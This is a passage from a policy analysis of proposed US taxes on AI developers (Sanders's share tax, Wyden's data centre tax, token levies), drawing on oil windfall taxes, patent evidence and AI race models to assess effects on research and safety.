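The bill largely rules out using public ownership of half of every leading developer to calm the race between them. Such ownership might otherwise be expected to have that effect, since an owner of all the rivals gains little when one beats another. But the bill forbids the commission to use its votes in competing companies in any way that coordinates their competitive conduct, and that would seem to cover an agreement to slow down together.

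Each year Congress could spend up to 5% of the fund's average value, less running costs, on direct payments to Americans and on needs such as health care and housing. In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office puts the fund at $7 trillion, which would allow about $350 billion a year. The source of the cash is unclear, because under the bill no payout can require the fund to sell its shares, and companies that lose money rarely pay dividends.

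### Taxes on data centres

Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, would tax the data centres on which developers train and run their models. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026) sets out a gross receipts tax on whoever operates a data centre in the United States. Developers that run their own data centres would pay the tax directly, while those that rent them would pay whatever operators passed on in higher prices.

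A company that runs its own models in its own data centre makes no sale, so it has no receipts to tax. Wyden's staff would solve this by setting a minimum taxable amount. This would be the sum of part of the cost of the building and equipment, the year's rent, wages and electricity, and a profit margin typical of the technology industry. The operator would pay tax on the higher of this minimum and its actual receipts. The rule would apply to the largest operators, for example those with more than $25 billion in data centre assets, and to data centres that mainly serve one very large customer.

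This may be the proposals' most awkward feature for safety research, because a tax on the cost of running a data centre applies to every hour of computing, including the hours a developer spends testing its models for dangerous behaviour. A tax on sales would not apply to these internal experiments, because nobody buys them. If the taxable minimum for a developer's data centres were $20 billion, the rate were 3%, and safety research used 5% of the computing power, the share in Gan's reference case, the tax would be $600 million, of which $30 million would fall on safety research.

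Wyden would also withdraw several tax breaks from data centres. His later draft adds to the list the research credit, which reduces a company's tax in proportion to its research spending. The tax would be lower for older equipment and would exempt small local operators. The plan hasn't solved the problem of data centres abroad, but the staff decided that data centres in space should pay if they serve American customers.

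Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona proposes a 10% tax on data centres' gross revenue. Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts would tax the energy they use, with larger data centres paying more. Representative Salinas of Oregon would charge data centres 1 cent per kilowatt-hour and expects to raise $1.76 billion a year. A data centre that drew 100 megawatts all year would pay about $8.8 million. Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona wants an AI Horizon Fund and has suggested taxing the industry's profits or revenues, but Tax Foundation, a think tank, notes that his plan does not specify the mechanism.

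### Laws that use revenue only as a threshold

Some AI safety laws set revenue thresholds for developers but don't tax their revenue. New York's RAISE Act requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. California's SB 53 uses the same threshold. The threshold spares small companies the paperwork, and all developers above it have the same basic duties regardless of revenue.

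These laws cost developers money through compliance, fines, and any fee a state charges to cover supervision. A supervision fee would depend on the regulator's budget rather than the developer's sales, so for a large developer it would probably be tiny compared with a 3% revenue tax. Much of what developers spend on compliance is also safety investment, unlike what they would pay under any of the taxes.

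Sanders's bill also uses a revenue threshold, but with far greater consequences. A company would owe nothing until its AI receipts exceeded $200 million, when it would owe the Treasury half of its shares. A company approaching that threshold would have a strong reason to stop growing.

### What one developer would owe

Suppose a hypothetical developer earns $50 billion in a year by selling 10 quadrillion tokens (a quadrillion is a million billion) at an average price of $5 per million. It spends $30 billion on research and $25 billion on everything else, so it loses $5 billion. Investors value the company at $500 billion.

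| Levy | Calculation | Owed for the year |
|---|---|---|
| 3% revenue levy | 3% of $50 billion | $1.5 billion |
| 50 cents per million tokens | 10 billion lots of a million tokens, at $0.50 each | $5 billion |
| 21% profit tax | No profit | Nothing |
| Windfall Clause schedule of 2020 | Profit is below the first threshold, about $117 billion | Nothing |
| 50% share tax | As many new shares as already exist | No cash, but shares worth about $250 billion |

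The revenue levy equals 5% of the research budget and raises the loss from $5 billion to $6.5 billion. Casar's bill would cost the same at its lowest rate if the revenue calculation gave the larger amount. The token tax doubles the original loss to $10 billion. These figures assume the developer doesn't pass the taxes on to customers.

The token tax is also the hardest to predict, because the price of tokens changes. Suppose the developer halved its price and customers used twice as many tokens. Revenue would still be $50 billion and the 3% levy would still be $1.5 billion, but the token tax would double to $10 billion. A tax on the price of tokens, such as Weinberg's surcharge, avoids this problem.

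The developer would owe no profit tax for the year. Tax law generally lets a company use a loss to reduce its taxable profit in future years, so at a rate of 21% the $5 billion loss could eventually save the developer up to $1.05 billion. Revenue and token taxes are owed even when the developer loses money, which is the main reason the choice of tax base matters for investment.

The share tax doesn't reduce the research budget in the first year, but it halves the existing owners' potential gains. It also makes raising money more expensive. To cover its loss, the developer sells $5 billion of shares to new investors, which raises its total value from $500 billion to $505 billion. The Treasury has to own half, or $252.5 billion, and the new investors own $5 billion. That leaves the earlier private owners with $247.5 billion, which is $2.5 billion less than they had before.

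The calculation assumes that public ownership does not itself change the company's value. If investors thought the commission would sacrifice profit for its other goals, the shares would be worth less and raising money would cost more.

### The case for these taxes, and the case against

Supporters note that the fastest-growing AI companies pay little tax. Ramzanali, who has also spoken in favour of Casar's bill, points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI make no profit and so pay no federal corporate income tax. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia make large profits but received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. About three quarters of federal revenue comes from taxes on labour, so if AI moves income from wages to the owners of capital, the government will collect less just as more people need its help.

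Casar gives a related reason for taxing AI sales instead of profits. He argues that sales of AI should grow as AI replaces workers, while a company's profits may have little to do with AI. Sanders's office describes AI as the product of humanity's collective knowledge and the creative work of tens of millions of people, and concludes that the public should own part of it and have the power to slow it down.

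Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University and one of Casar's supporters, argues that the tax will raise little money if predictions of mass job losses are wrong. That seems too generous to the bill, because AI could make people more productive and bring in enormously more revenue without raising unemployment, and the developer in the example would still owe $1.5 billion.

Critics object mainly to singling out one industry. The libertarian Cato Institute, in *Senator Wyden’s Data Center Tax Bill Mistakes REITs for an AI Subsidy*, argues for taxing all business income once and at the same rate. One of the tax breaks Wyden would withdraw lets a company deduct the full cost of equipment in the year it buys it, which Cato considers neutral treatment and not a subsidy. Cato would abolish the research credit, but for every firm.

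Cato also warns that even a low single-digit tax on data centre revenue could push total taxes above 100% of profits in some parts of the country. This is plausible for a business with thin margins. A data centre that makes $5 of profit on $100 of receipts would pay $3 under a 3% tax, or 60% of its profit, before any property tax or income tax. One that makes $30 on the same receipts would pay 10%. The warning is therefore much more serious for operators in competitive markets than for those that can set high prices.

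Tax Foundation analysts told Thomson Reuters' readers that Wyden's plan and a narrower bill from Senator Mark Warner could drive data centres overseas, because neither reaches investment outside the United States. They would rather tax the profits that AI produces. Cato's Scott Lincicome similarly warns that blocking data centres could send them overseas, but he also expects companies to build them without subsidies because demand is so strong. If he is right about demand, a small tax would presumably not drive many of them away.

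Gordon and Patel complain that lawmakers have chosen a tax before deciding what it is for. They expect a special tax on AI to slow AI adoption without raising enough to make much difference to the national debt, and they prefer heavier taxes on capital in general.

The two sides disagree most sharply about companies like the one in the example, which has huge sales and no profit. Supporters say such a company shows why a profit tax is not enough, while critics reply that it has no gains to share yet. Both positions are reasonable, but under the critics' alternative the public could get nothing for years from a company that was already changing the labour market. The argument is mostly about jobs, fairness and growth, and hardly mentions safety research.

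### Prospects after the November 2026 elections

Congress had passed none of these bills when Democrats won both chambers in November 2026. Casar's bill had gone to two House committees, and BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) shows Sanders's bill in committee since 18 June. Casar's, Sanders's and Salinas's bills all lapse when the new Congress begins in January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The levies proposed by Amodei and Weinberg, and the wealth fund proposed by OpenAI, remain suggestions.

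The new majority helps these proposals but does not guarantee that any will pass. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the Democrats at 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Most bills need 60 votes there, and President Trump can veto legislation until January 2029 (National Law Review, *Blue Wave, New AI Rules*). Some tax measures need only a simple majority in the Senate, but Trump can veto those too. Republicans in Congress have said little about a new AI tax, according to a tax adviser interviewed in Leddy's *Republicans hesitant on AI taxes, says expert*. Trump told reporters in June that he would talk to AI executives about "giving back" to the public, so his position may not be fixed.

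Wyden's plan has the best-placed sponsor, since he will chair the Senate Finance Committee, which writes tax law. He released draft legislation this autumn with the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, and two other senators. The draft does not yet specify a tax rate, but Mayer Brown's *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026) reports that it would set a higher rate for data centres that serve the largest cloud companies.

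Akin's *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026) suggests that Congress may start by withdrawing tax breaks, since some Republicans already support that. Warner's bill would end the immediate deduction for equipment in AI data centres and raise an estimated $29.9 billion over ten years. Mayer Brown and Akin are law firms that advise businesses on such taxes, so they have some reason to make new ones sound close. Even so, Mayer Brown thinks a standalone data centre tax is unlikely to pass.

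Mayer Brown thinks Congress is more likely to attach the tax to a bill it has to pass anyway, such as the renewal of the highway programme, which needs more than $100 billion in new revenue. A tax to pay for roads would take money from AI developers like any other, but Congress would have committed the proceeds before anyone could ask for a share for safety research.

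## Does it matter whether revenue, profit or windfall is taxed?

Critics of the current bills would rather tax AI profits than AI sales, and economic theory gives them some support. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) centres on the distinction between the normal return, which investors need, allowing for risk, before they will fund a project, and rent, which is any return above that. A government can take any part of the rent and investors will still be glad they invested. If it takes more than the rent, they would have done better elsewhere and will invest less next time. Korinek and Lockwood therefore favour taxing rents heavily wherever a government can identify them.

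They treat taxes only as a way to raise money and set aside their use in discouraging harm, including existential risk. They call a tax efficient if it leaves investment unchanged. If developers are investing too much in dangerous capabilities, a less efficient tax might be safer.

### The effect on spending

Suppose a firm spends s on research and earns b(s) in revenue from it, with each extra dollar of spending bringing in less than the one before. The firm wants b(s) − s to be as large as possible, so it keeps spending until the last dollar brings in exactly one dollar. If b′(s) is the revenue from one more dollar of spending, the firm's rule is

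b′(s) = 1.

Under a revenue tax at rate t, the firm keeps only (1 − t)b(s) but still pays the whole of s. Its rule becomes

(1 − t)b′(s) = 1.

Under a 10% revenue tax, the last dollar a firm spends on research has to bring in about $1.11 to break even. The firm therefore drops any research that would have earned between $1 and $1.11 per dollar spent.

A profit tax with full and immediate deduction of costs leaves the firm with (1 − t)[b(s) − s]. At a 10% rate, the government takes a tenth of the revenue but also bears a tenth of the cost. The spending that maximizes b(s) − s also maximizes 90% of it, so the firm's best choice of s still satisfies b′(s) = 1.

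The table gives a worked example with b(s) = 20√s, so b′(s) = 10/√s. The profit tax rate is 18%, chosen so that both taxes raise the same amount.

| $ million | No tax | 10% revenue tax | 18% profit tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research spending | 100 | 81 | 100 |
| Revenue | 200 | 180 | 200 |
| Tax | 0 | 18 | 18 |
| Left for the firm | 100 | 81 | 82 |

The revenue tax cuts research spending by 19%, and the profit tax doesn't cut it. A 3% revenue tax, the rate in several of the American proposals, would cut spending in this example by about 6%. The size of the cut depends heavily on how fast the returns to research diminish. If b(s) rose with s to the power 0.2 instead of 0.5, the same 3% tax would cut spending by less than 4%. With a power of 0.8, the cut would be 14%.

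Real profit taxes often fall between the two cases because companies must wait for their deductions. If the delay makes deducting a dollar worth only as much as deducting 90 cents immediately, a 21% profit tax lowers spending in the example from 100 to about 95. In *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment*, Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson oppose ending immediate deduction for AI data centres, arguing that a neutral tax code would let businesses recover their investment costs. They estimate that ending it would raise money at first but lose money from 2034, because companies would take the same deductions later.

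A revenue tax also doesn't account for how much rent a company earns. Michel (2026) points out in *Senator Wyden's AI Tax Could Push Data Center Tax Rates Above 100* that it therefore burdens companies with the thinnest margins the most.

The formula covers safety research only where the research earns money. Some developers also fund research that mainly protects third parties, either from conviction or because the law requires it, and the choice of tax changes how much that research costs their owners. Under a 20% profit tax with full deduction, a developer that spends $1 million on such research saves $200,000 in tax, so the cost to its owners is $800,000, compared with the full $1 million under a revenue tax.

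### Why a windfall is hard to define in advance

The example above assumed that the firm knew what its research would earn. Suppose instead that a project costs 100 and has an even chance of paying 250 or nothing. It pays 125 on average, so its expected gain is 25. A government then imposes a 50% tax on profit above 100. If the project succeeds, the profit is 150 and the tax is 25. The firm can easily afford this and keeps a profit of 125. But the tax cuts the expected gain from 25 to 12.5, because it reduces the gain from success while investors still lose the whole 100 if the project fails.

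The tax hurts projects more when they are less likely to succeed. The three projects in this table each cost 100 and have an expected gain of 25 before tax.

| Project | Profit if it succeeds | Tax if it succeeds | Expected gain after tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays 125 for certain | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Pays 250 half the time | 150 | 25 | 12.5 |
| Pays 1,250 one time in ten | 1,150 | 525 | −27.5 |

No sensible investor would fund the last project after the tax, even though the project would owe nothing 90% of the time. Building frontier AI is probably more like this project than the certain one, at least for a young company.

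Korinek and Lockwood recognize this problem and distinguish true rents, which investors could expect from the start, from returns that look excessive afterwards but only compensate for earlier risk. A tax authority sees the 1,150 of profit but not the nine similar projects that failed. Raising the threshold helps but cannot solve the problem, because it also leaves more of the rent on safe investments untaxed.

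The government could instead share the losses. Under a 50% tax on all profit that also refunds half of any loss, the even-chance project brings its investors 75 if it succeeds and costs them 50 if it fails. Their expected gain is 12.5, the same as under the windfall tax, but they have only 50 at risk instead of 100. The tax halves both the possible gain and the possible loss, so investors who liked the original gamble can invest in twice as many such projects. Without the refund, the same tax would leave them with an expected loss of 12.5.

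Korinek and Lockwood say that this equal treatment of gains and losses is hard to implement. A government would have to pay failing companies, some of which might have invented their losses. Tax systems more often let a company deduct a loss from later profits, which doesn't help a company that never makes a profit. The Windfall Clause doesn't refund losses either.

### Where windfall clauses and token taxes fit

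Korinek and Lockwood recommend adopting windfall clauses, public wealth funds and wider ownership of AI companies early, before AI replaces workers on a large scale. They value all three as insurance because they bring in little if AI disappoints and a great deal if it transforms the economy. They also say these measures avoid the distortion caused by taxing normal returns.

That seems right for a public fund that buys shares at the market price, because the fund shares any loss. It is more doubtful for a windfall clause, which takes money from developers that succeed without compensating those that fail. A clause can therefore reduce the normal return on a risky investment, as the windfall tax did in the table.

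Token taxes belong to a later stage in their scheme, when wages have shrunk as a source of tax revenue and governments rely more on taxing consumption. Even then, the taxes would cover only AI services that people buy for themselves and would exempt business use, as a value-added tax in effect does. Taxing the AI that a law firm or a factory uses would push the business towards costlier ways of working. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a token tax with the same exemption and suggest phasing it in only once AI profits reach transformative levels. By contrast, businesses that use AI would pay the 10% surcharge that Gabriel Weinberg suggested.

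A token tax on consumers would still affect research, because it would make AI more expensive relative to its substitutes, which a uniform tax on all consumption would not do. People would buy less AI, and the developer would earn less from any improvement to its models.

### How much could customers pay?

A developer may recover part of a revenue or token tax by raising its prices, but it can still have less money for research if the higher prices drive customers away. Suppose it sells 100 subscriptions at $10 each and spends $4 on serving each customer, which leaves $600 for research and profit. If a 10% revenue tax is introduced and the developer raises its price to $11.11, it still receives $10 per subscription after tax, so its customers pay the whole tax. But if ten customers leave because of the higher price, the developer has 90 × $6 = $540 for research and profit, 10% less than before.

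How much a company can raise its price to cover a tax depends mostly on whether customers can buy from a seller who doesn't pay it. *Crude Oil Windfall Profits Taxes* (Congressional Research Service, 2022) makes this point about oil. If a tax covers only domestic producers, refiners can buy imports instead, so the producers have to absorb the tax. If it covers imports too, producers can probably pass on some of the cost, unless smaller producers are exempt and can undercut them.

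Foreign developers, small developers below a revenue threshold and open-weight models that a business runs itself could all have the same effect as untaxed oil. Exempting them would keep prices down for customers but leave the largest developers, whose safety research probably matters most, bearing more of the tax. Irwin and colleagues list pass-through among the questions that researchers still need to model, so any estimate of it for AI is a guess.

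A profit tax with full deduction of costs gives a company no reason to change its prices, at least in the short run, because the price that earned the most profit before the tax still earns the most after it.

### The American oil tax of 1980

In 1980 the United States tried to tax a large windfall from oil. The government had held down the price of most American oil since 1971. In April 1979 President Carter announced that the controls would end in stages and proposed a tax on the resulting gains, which he signed into law a year later. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Crude Oil Windfall Profit Tax of the 1980s*, oil from older fields had been selling for about $6 a barrel and would sell for about $24 without controls. The owners had expected only the controlled price when they decided to produce much of this oil, so the increase was about as close to a pure windfall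 as a government is likely to find.

Despite its name, the US windfall profit tax on oil taxed part of the selling price rather than profit. It took a percentage of the difference between the selling price and a base price that was not closely related to the cost of production. Congress tried to set lower rates for oil whose production was most likely to respond to higher prices. The major companies paid 70% on oil from older fields, while the rate on newly discovered oil was 30% at first and later 22.5%.

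Even so, the tax reduced output. Producers pump an extra barrel only if the price after tax covers the cost of pumping it, and the tax made some barrels unprofitable. The Congressional Research Service estimated that the tax lowered American oil production by 1.2% to 4.8% from 1980 to 1986. That range depends on its assumptions about how strongly producers respond to price.

*Taxes and US Oil Production* (Rao, 2018) used monthly records from 140,672 California wells to measure how taxes affected output. Wells that sold similar oil on the same market could face very different tax rates, depending on factors such as whether they had been producing in 1978. Rao could therefore compare how each well's output changed as its after-tax price rose or fell relative to that of other wells, while controlling for anything that affected all wells in a given month, such as expectations about future prices.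 A 10% fall in the after-tax price reduced output by roughly 3% to 4%. Almost all of the fall came from wells that stayed open but pumped more slowly. Few wells closed, and Rao found no clear sign that companies had shifted production to their lightly taxed wells.

This is strong evidence that a tax on sales can reduce activity even when the seller's gain is a real windfall. It is weaker evidence about research, because the closest parallel in the oil business is exploration, and Rao's estimate covers only wells that already existed. The Department of Energy's *The Windfall Profit Tax* concluded that the tax deterred new investment, but it did so while the Reagan administration was seeking to repeal the tax.

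Producers had about a year's warning of the tax and knew it would end, since the law provided for it to phase out by the early 1990s. That gave them a reason to leave oil in the ground and sell it later, so Rao considers the estimate an upper limit for the effect of a permanent tax on existing wells. An AI developer can't save this year's sales until a tax expires, so sales would presumably be delayed much less in AI.

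The tax also raised only $80 billion of the $393 billion forecast, because the price of oil fell. By 1987 it was raising almost nothing, and Congress repealed it the following year.

### Energy levies since 2022

European energy companies had much less warning. When fuel prices soared in 2022, governments introduced taxes on profits that companies were already earning from fields and power stations built years before. Palansky's *Taxing windfall profits in the energy sector*, a study from the Tax Justice Network, which campaigns against tax avoidance, calculates that the European Union's levy on the excess profits of 2022 and 2023 could have raised €73.8 billion, nearly three times what governments reported collecting. It also finds evidence that large multinationals moved profits to countries without the tax. AI developers might find this even easier, because they can transfer a model's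 ownership to a foreign subsidiary, whereas energy companies cannot move a gas field.

A surprise tax can't discourage investment that has already happened. In Korinek and Lockwood's model, an unexpected one-off tax on existing capital does less harm than a continuing tax on the normal return. But they consider it impractical, partly because it resembles expropriation and partly because a government that has imposed such a tax once will struggle to persuade anyone that it won't do so again.

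A surprise windfall tax can become one that companies expect, as happened in Britain. The Conservative government introduced the Energy Profits Levy on North Sea oil and gas in 2022. Bloomberg's *UK Keeps Oil and Gas Windfall Tax in Blow to Industry* (2025) reported that the Labour government would keep it until March 2030, long after the price surge. With other taxes, it brings the total rate on the companies' profits to 78%, according to OGV Energy (2026). The consultancy Westwood Energy complained that the industry was paying a windfall tax on windfall prices "that do not exist".

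In theory, even a 78% tax rate need not stop investment. *Oil and gas revenues* (2025), from the OBR, Britain's official budget forecaster, explains that the main tax on North Sea profits lets companies deduct virtually all investment in the first year. Problems arise when the rate changes after a company invests but before it earns the return. The table shows a project that costs 100 and later earns 200, with the full cost deducted at the rate that applies when the company spends the money.

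| Tax rate | Cost after the deduction | Earnings after tax |
|---|---|---|
| No tax | 100 | 200 |
| 78% throughout | 22 | 44 |
| 40% when spending, 78% when earning | 60 | 44 |

If a company invests 100, gets immediate tax relief on the full amount, and later receives a taxable 200, a steady 78% tax still lets it double its money, from 22 to 44 after tax. If the rate rises from 40% to 78% after it invests, the company has put in 60 and gets back 44, a loss of 16. A company that fears such a rise may reject the project even if the rise never happens.

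The industry says this has happened. Its lobby group, Offshore Energies UK, claims that abolishing the levy in 2026 would trigger £50 billion of investment, according to S&P Global.

OEUK's *Chancellor faces key decision on North Sea tax* adds that the levy's forecast receipts for 2023 to 2028 have fallen from £65.7 billion to £21.1 billion. Neither figure is conclusive, because the £50 billion comes from companies that want a tax cut, and lower energy prices would have reduced the levy's receipts anyway.

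Britain plans to replace the levy with a permanent tax that applies only when oil and gas prices pass set thresholds. This removes some uncertainty, because companies will know the rules before they invest. EconPol's *Excess Profit Taxes* recommends roughly this, although it would avoid tying the tax to particular price levels. The new tax will fall on revenue above the threshold, although theory favours taxing profit and Westwood Energy notes that many of those the government consulted wanted that too.

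Within a model generation or two, AI developers would probably take a surprise levy into account in almost every investment decision. They replace their models quickly and most of their spending is still to come, whereas much of what an oil company earns this year comes from wells it drilled long ago.

### Corporate tax and inventors

Evidence on corporate income tax bears more directly on research. In *Taxation and Innovation in the Twentieth Century*, Akcigit, Grigsby and colleagues built a record of everyone who had patented an invention in the United States since 1920 and linked it to a history of state taxes, so they could follow both individual inventors and states as tax rates changed.

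In their summary for Microeconomic Insights, Akcigit and colleagues report that when the share of profit a company keeps after tax rises by 1%, innovation in a state rises by between 1.3% and 2.8%. If a state raises its corporate tax from 5% to 8%, for example, companies keep 92% of their profit instead of 95%, a fall of about 3.2%. This would reduce the state's innovation by roughly 4% to 9%. In an earlier version of the study, they found that higher taxes reduced the number of inventions but not their average quality.

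These effects are large for a tax on profit, which in the simple theory should do no harm. One explanation is that real corporate taxes differ from the one in the theory, because companies wait for some deductions and don't get refunds when they fail. Another is that inventors move between states. The effect on individual inventors is only about half as large as the effect on states, since a state also loses the inventors who leave. A national levy on AI would give developers no reason to move from California to Texas, so the effect on individual inventors is the better guide, unless developers can easily move abroad.

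Unlike the energy levies, state tax changes are also usually meant to last. Companies and inventors could plan around them, so the estimates probably reflect expected taxes more than sudden ones. That makes them more relevant to a permanent levy on developers than the North Sea evidence. But they are estimates of patenting, and a developer that finds a better way to test a model for deception may well publish it or keep it secret rather than patent it.

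## Would a smaller prize make competing developers more careful?

The evidence from oil, energy and patents describes how firms respond to a tax on their own earnings. A levy might also change how AI developers respond to one another, by reducing the value of finishing first. No government or group of companies has tried this, so the argument relies almost entirely on mathematical models of races.

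### A race in which caution costs speed

Much of this work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, which it cannot change, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that ruins everyone.

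A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the follower has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, and its payoff from winning would then be about s − Δ. If it stays behind, it gets (1 − e)s. The leader can take more precautions until these two payoffs are equal:

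s − Δ = (1 − e)s, so s = Δ/e.

If Δ/e is more than 1, the leader simply chooses complete safety.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4, which means a 60% chance of disaster. The leader would prefer to be more careful. But if it raised its safety to 0.5, the follower would get a payoff of 0.25 by staying behind and almost 0.3 by overtaking, so it would overtake, taking even fewer precautions than the leader. In equilibrium the follower never wins, but the leader keeps its safety low to avoid being overtaken.

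The formula suggests that a longer lead or less enmity would make developers more careful. Armstrong and colleagues proposed reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technology and merging projects, and a levy might reduce it financially.

### Adding a windfall clause

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added a pledge to the same race. The winner gives a fixed share τ of the prize to good causes, a much simpler rule than the rising rates that O'Keefe and colleagues proposed. The model uses "donation enmity", d, to measure how bad the donation is for a developer compared with disaster. A developer values a donated dollar as much as one it keeps if d is 0, and not at all if d is 1.

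The winner keeps 1 − τ of the prize and values the rest at τ(1 − d), so success is now worth 1 − τd to it instead of 1. The loser values what the winner keeps at (1 − τ)(1 − e) and the donation at τ(1 − d). After some algebra, the race turns out to be the old one with a lower enmity, equal to e multiplied by

(1 − τ)/(1 − τd).

If the developers in the example pledge half the prize and d is 0.2, the multiplier is 0.5/0.9, which lowers enmity from 0.5 to about 0.278. The leader's safety rises from 0.4 to 0.2/0.278, or 0.72. Its payoff rises from 0.4 to 0.9 × 0.72, or about 0.65, because it is far more likely to survive to keep the other half and it values most of what the donation buys. The follower's payoff rises from 0.2 to 0.47. A pledge of about 65% would give complete safety and raise the leader's payoff to 0.87. Any larger pledge would cost the leader money without improving safety.

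Both developers would want to sign this clause. Bova and colleagues find that firms often would, and that they gain most from a clause when the race is most dangerous. In their standard case, where two firms do not yet know who will lead, signing away the entire prize is rational if d is at most about 0.4. When the leader is known, as in the example above, a well-chosen clause benefits both firms for any d up to about 0.71.

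This partly answers a worry O'Keefe and colleagues had about the original proposal, that a firm with a clear prospect of a windfall would be less willing to sign. In the race model, such a firm often still wants the clause because it protects the firm from a reckless rival. But a leader so far ahead that it would choose complete safety anyway gains nothing from signing. The result also requires developers to believe that a disaster is likely and would ruin them; a board that put the chance at 1% would see the clause mostly as a cost.

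### Do developers have to value what the levy pays for?

Throughout the table, the lead is 0.2, the enmity is 0.5 and the levy is half the prize; only the developers' view of the spending varies.

| Donation enmity (d) | Leader's safety | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| No levy | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 0 (as good as keeping the money) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
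| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| 1 (worth nothing to developers) | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

When d is 1, the levy has no effect on safety. It halves both the leader's and the follower's payoffs, so overtaking is as tempting as before. In this model, a levy makes developers more careful only if they place some value on what the levy funds.

A tax and a windfall clause of equal size could therefore have different effects. Developers that negotiate a clause can pick causes they all support, such as medical research, while Congress might spend the same sum on highways. But a tax has the advantage that a government could impose it even when developers would never sign an equivalent clause. In the row where d is 0.8, for example, safety improves but both developers end up worse off.

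The result for d = 1 depends on the questionable assumption that taxing the winner also reduces 1 − e, the benefit the follower gets from a rival's success. This is true if the benefit comes from the rival's profits, perhaps because the follower's owners also hold shares in the rival. But some of the benefit may come from living in a world with new medicines and faster growth, and a tax on the winner does not reduce that part.

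Suppose the follower keeps its whole consolation. Overtaking is now worth (1 − τ)(s − Δ), while staying behind is still worth (1 − e)s, and the leader's safety becomes

s = (1 − τ)Δ/(e − τ).

A 25% levy then raises safety from 0.4 to 0.6, even if every developer thinks the government will waste the money. A 37.5% levy gives complete safety. So it helps if developers value the spending, but it may not be essential. Gan's race model, in which a levy has to fall more heavily on the winner, also suggests this. The levy has to narrow the gap between winning and losing, by making losing better or winning worse.

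### Would chief executives race to control the donations?

A levy can also widen the gap. An online essay, *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, argues that a windfall clause would do this in practice, because the winning firm's chief executive would direct the donations.

In an ordinary company, a chief executive has little profit to spend freely, because the board oversees dividends and acquisitions. Suppose a founder owns 10% of the shares, and a clause gives half the profits to charity and lets the founder decide where they go. The founder's personal share falls from 10% of the profits to 5%, but the founder also controls the 50% that goes to charity. Founders can't spend that money on themselves, but they can use it to support their political causes, which may be worth more than the lost 5% to someone who is already very rich.

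The losers' position also gets worse. Rival executives probably own shares in the winner, directly or through funds, and those shares would pay less. The executives might also strongly dislike what the winner does with the money. The essay suggests that many technology executives would care more about keeping trillions of dollars from a political opponent than about beating a company with ordinary shareholders.

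The race model can show how serious this might be. Suppose again that the clause gives away half the prize. The winner chooses the causes, so its d is 0.2, but the loser sees no value in them, so its d is 1. The follower now gets 0.9(s − 0.2) by overtaking and 0.25s by staying behind. The leader's safety falls from 0.4 to about 0.28. In this example, the clause improves safety only if the follower's d is below 0.6.

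One reader of the essay objected that O'Keefe and colleagues had proposed paying an independent trust, so the chief executive would not control the money. The essay's author replied that no firm known to have made such a pledge had set up a binding trust, and that management would have a lot of influence over the design of any trust a firm did set up. Another reader asked whether board oversight would help. The author thought it would stop the worst abuses but leave the chief executive free to choose between causes, especially at technology companies whose founders have extra votes or friendly boards.

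A third suggestion was to let shareholders direct the donations in proportion to their holdings. The author agreed that this would reduce the executive's reason to race. But it would also weaken the clause, since shareholders who already give to charity could count the windfall towards what they planned to give anyway.

The essay's remedy is to name the beneficiaries in advance, ideally the same ones for every firm. Its candidates include the US government, a fund that buys shares around the world and never sells them, and everyone, through equal cash payments.

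The objection seems right about a vague pledge but much weaker against a well-drafted contract. It is also a reason to prefer taxes to voluntary clauses, because tax revenue goes to the same treasury whichever developer wins, and no executive can gain control of it by winning.

### How much depends on the assumptions?

The leads in these models are fixed, but a real levy could change them. If the leader pays and its closest rival is exempt, perhaps because it is small or foreign, the rival can spend more on catching up. If the levy of half the prize, with d at 0.2, also cuts the lead from 0.2 to 0.1, safety is 0.36, slightly lower than with no levy.

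A related problem is that investors might prefer a developer that hasn't signed. Bova and colleagues avoid this by having the clause take effect only if every competitor signs. In the example, the clause would still help if only the leader signed. The follower would keep the whole prize if it won, because it hadn't signed, but it would also value the leader's donation. It would therefore get s − 0.2 by overtaking and 0.65s by staying behind, and the leader's safety would rise from 0.4 to 0.57. But if investors' preference for the unsigned follower shortened the lead from 0.2 to 0.14, the leader's safety would fall back to 0.4.

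What developers know about each other matters as well. Armstrong and colleagues found that teams are safest when nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. If each team knows only its own capability, a team's safety is

s = c/(1 + e(n − 1)),

where n is the number of teams. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and a capability of 0.6, this gives 0.4, the same as in the earlier example. But the clause that previously raised safety to 0.72 now raises it only to 0.47. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that safety responds very strongly to enmity in the version with full information. AI developers know something about their rivals' progress but keep some of their best systems private, so the true effect might lie somewhere between the two figures.

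The models also allow only one winner, and Bova and colleagues leave races with several winners to later research. Several developers now sell competing AI systems. If that continues, developers lose less by coming second than they do in the models, so they have less reason to hurry and there is less haste for a levy to reduce.

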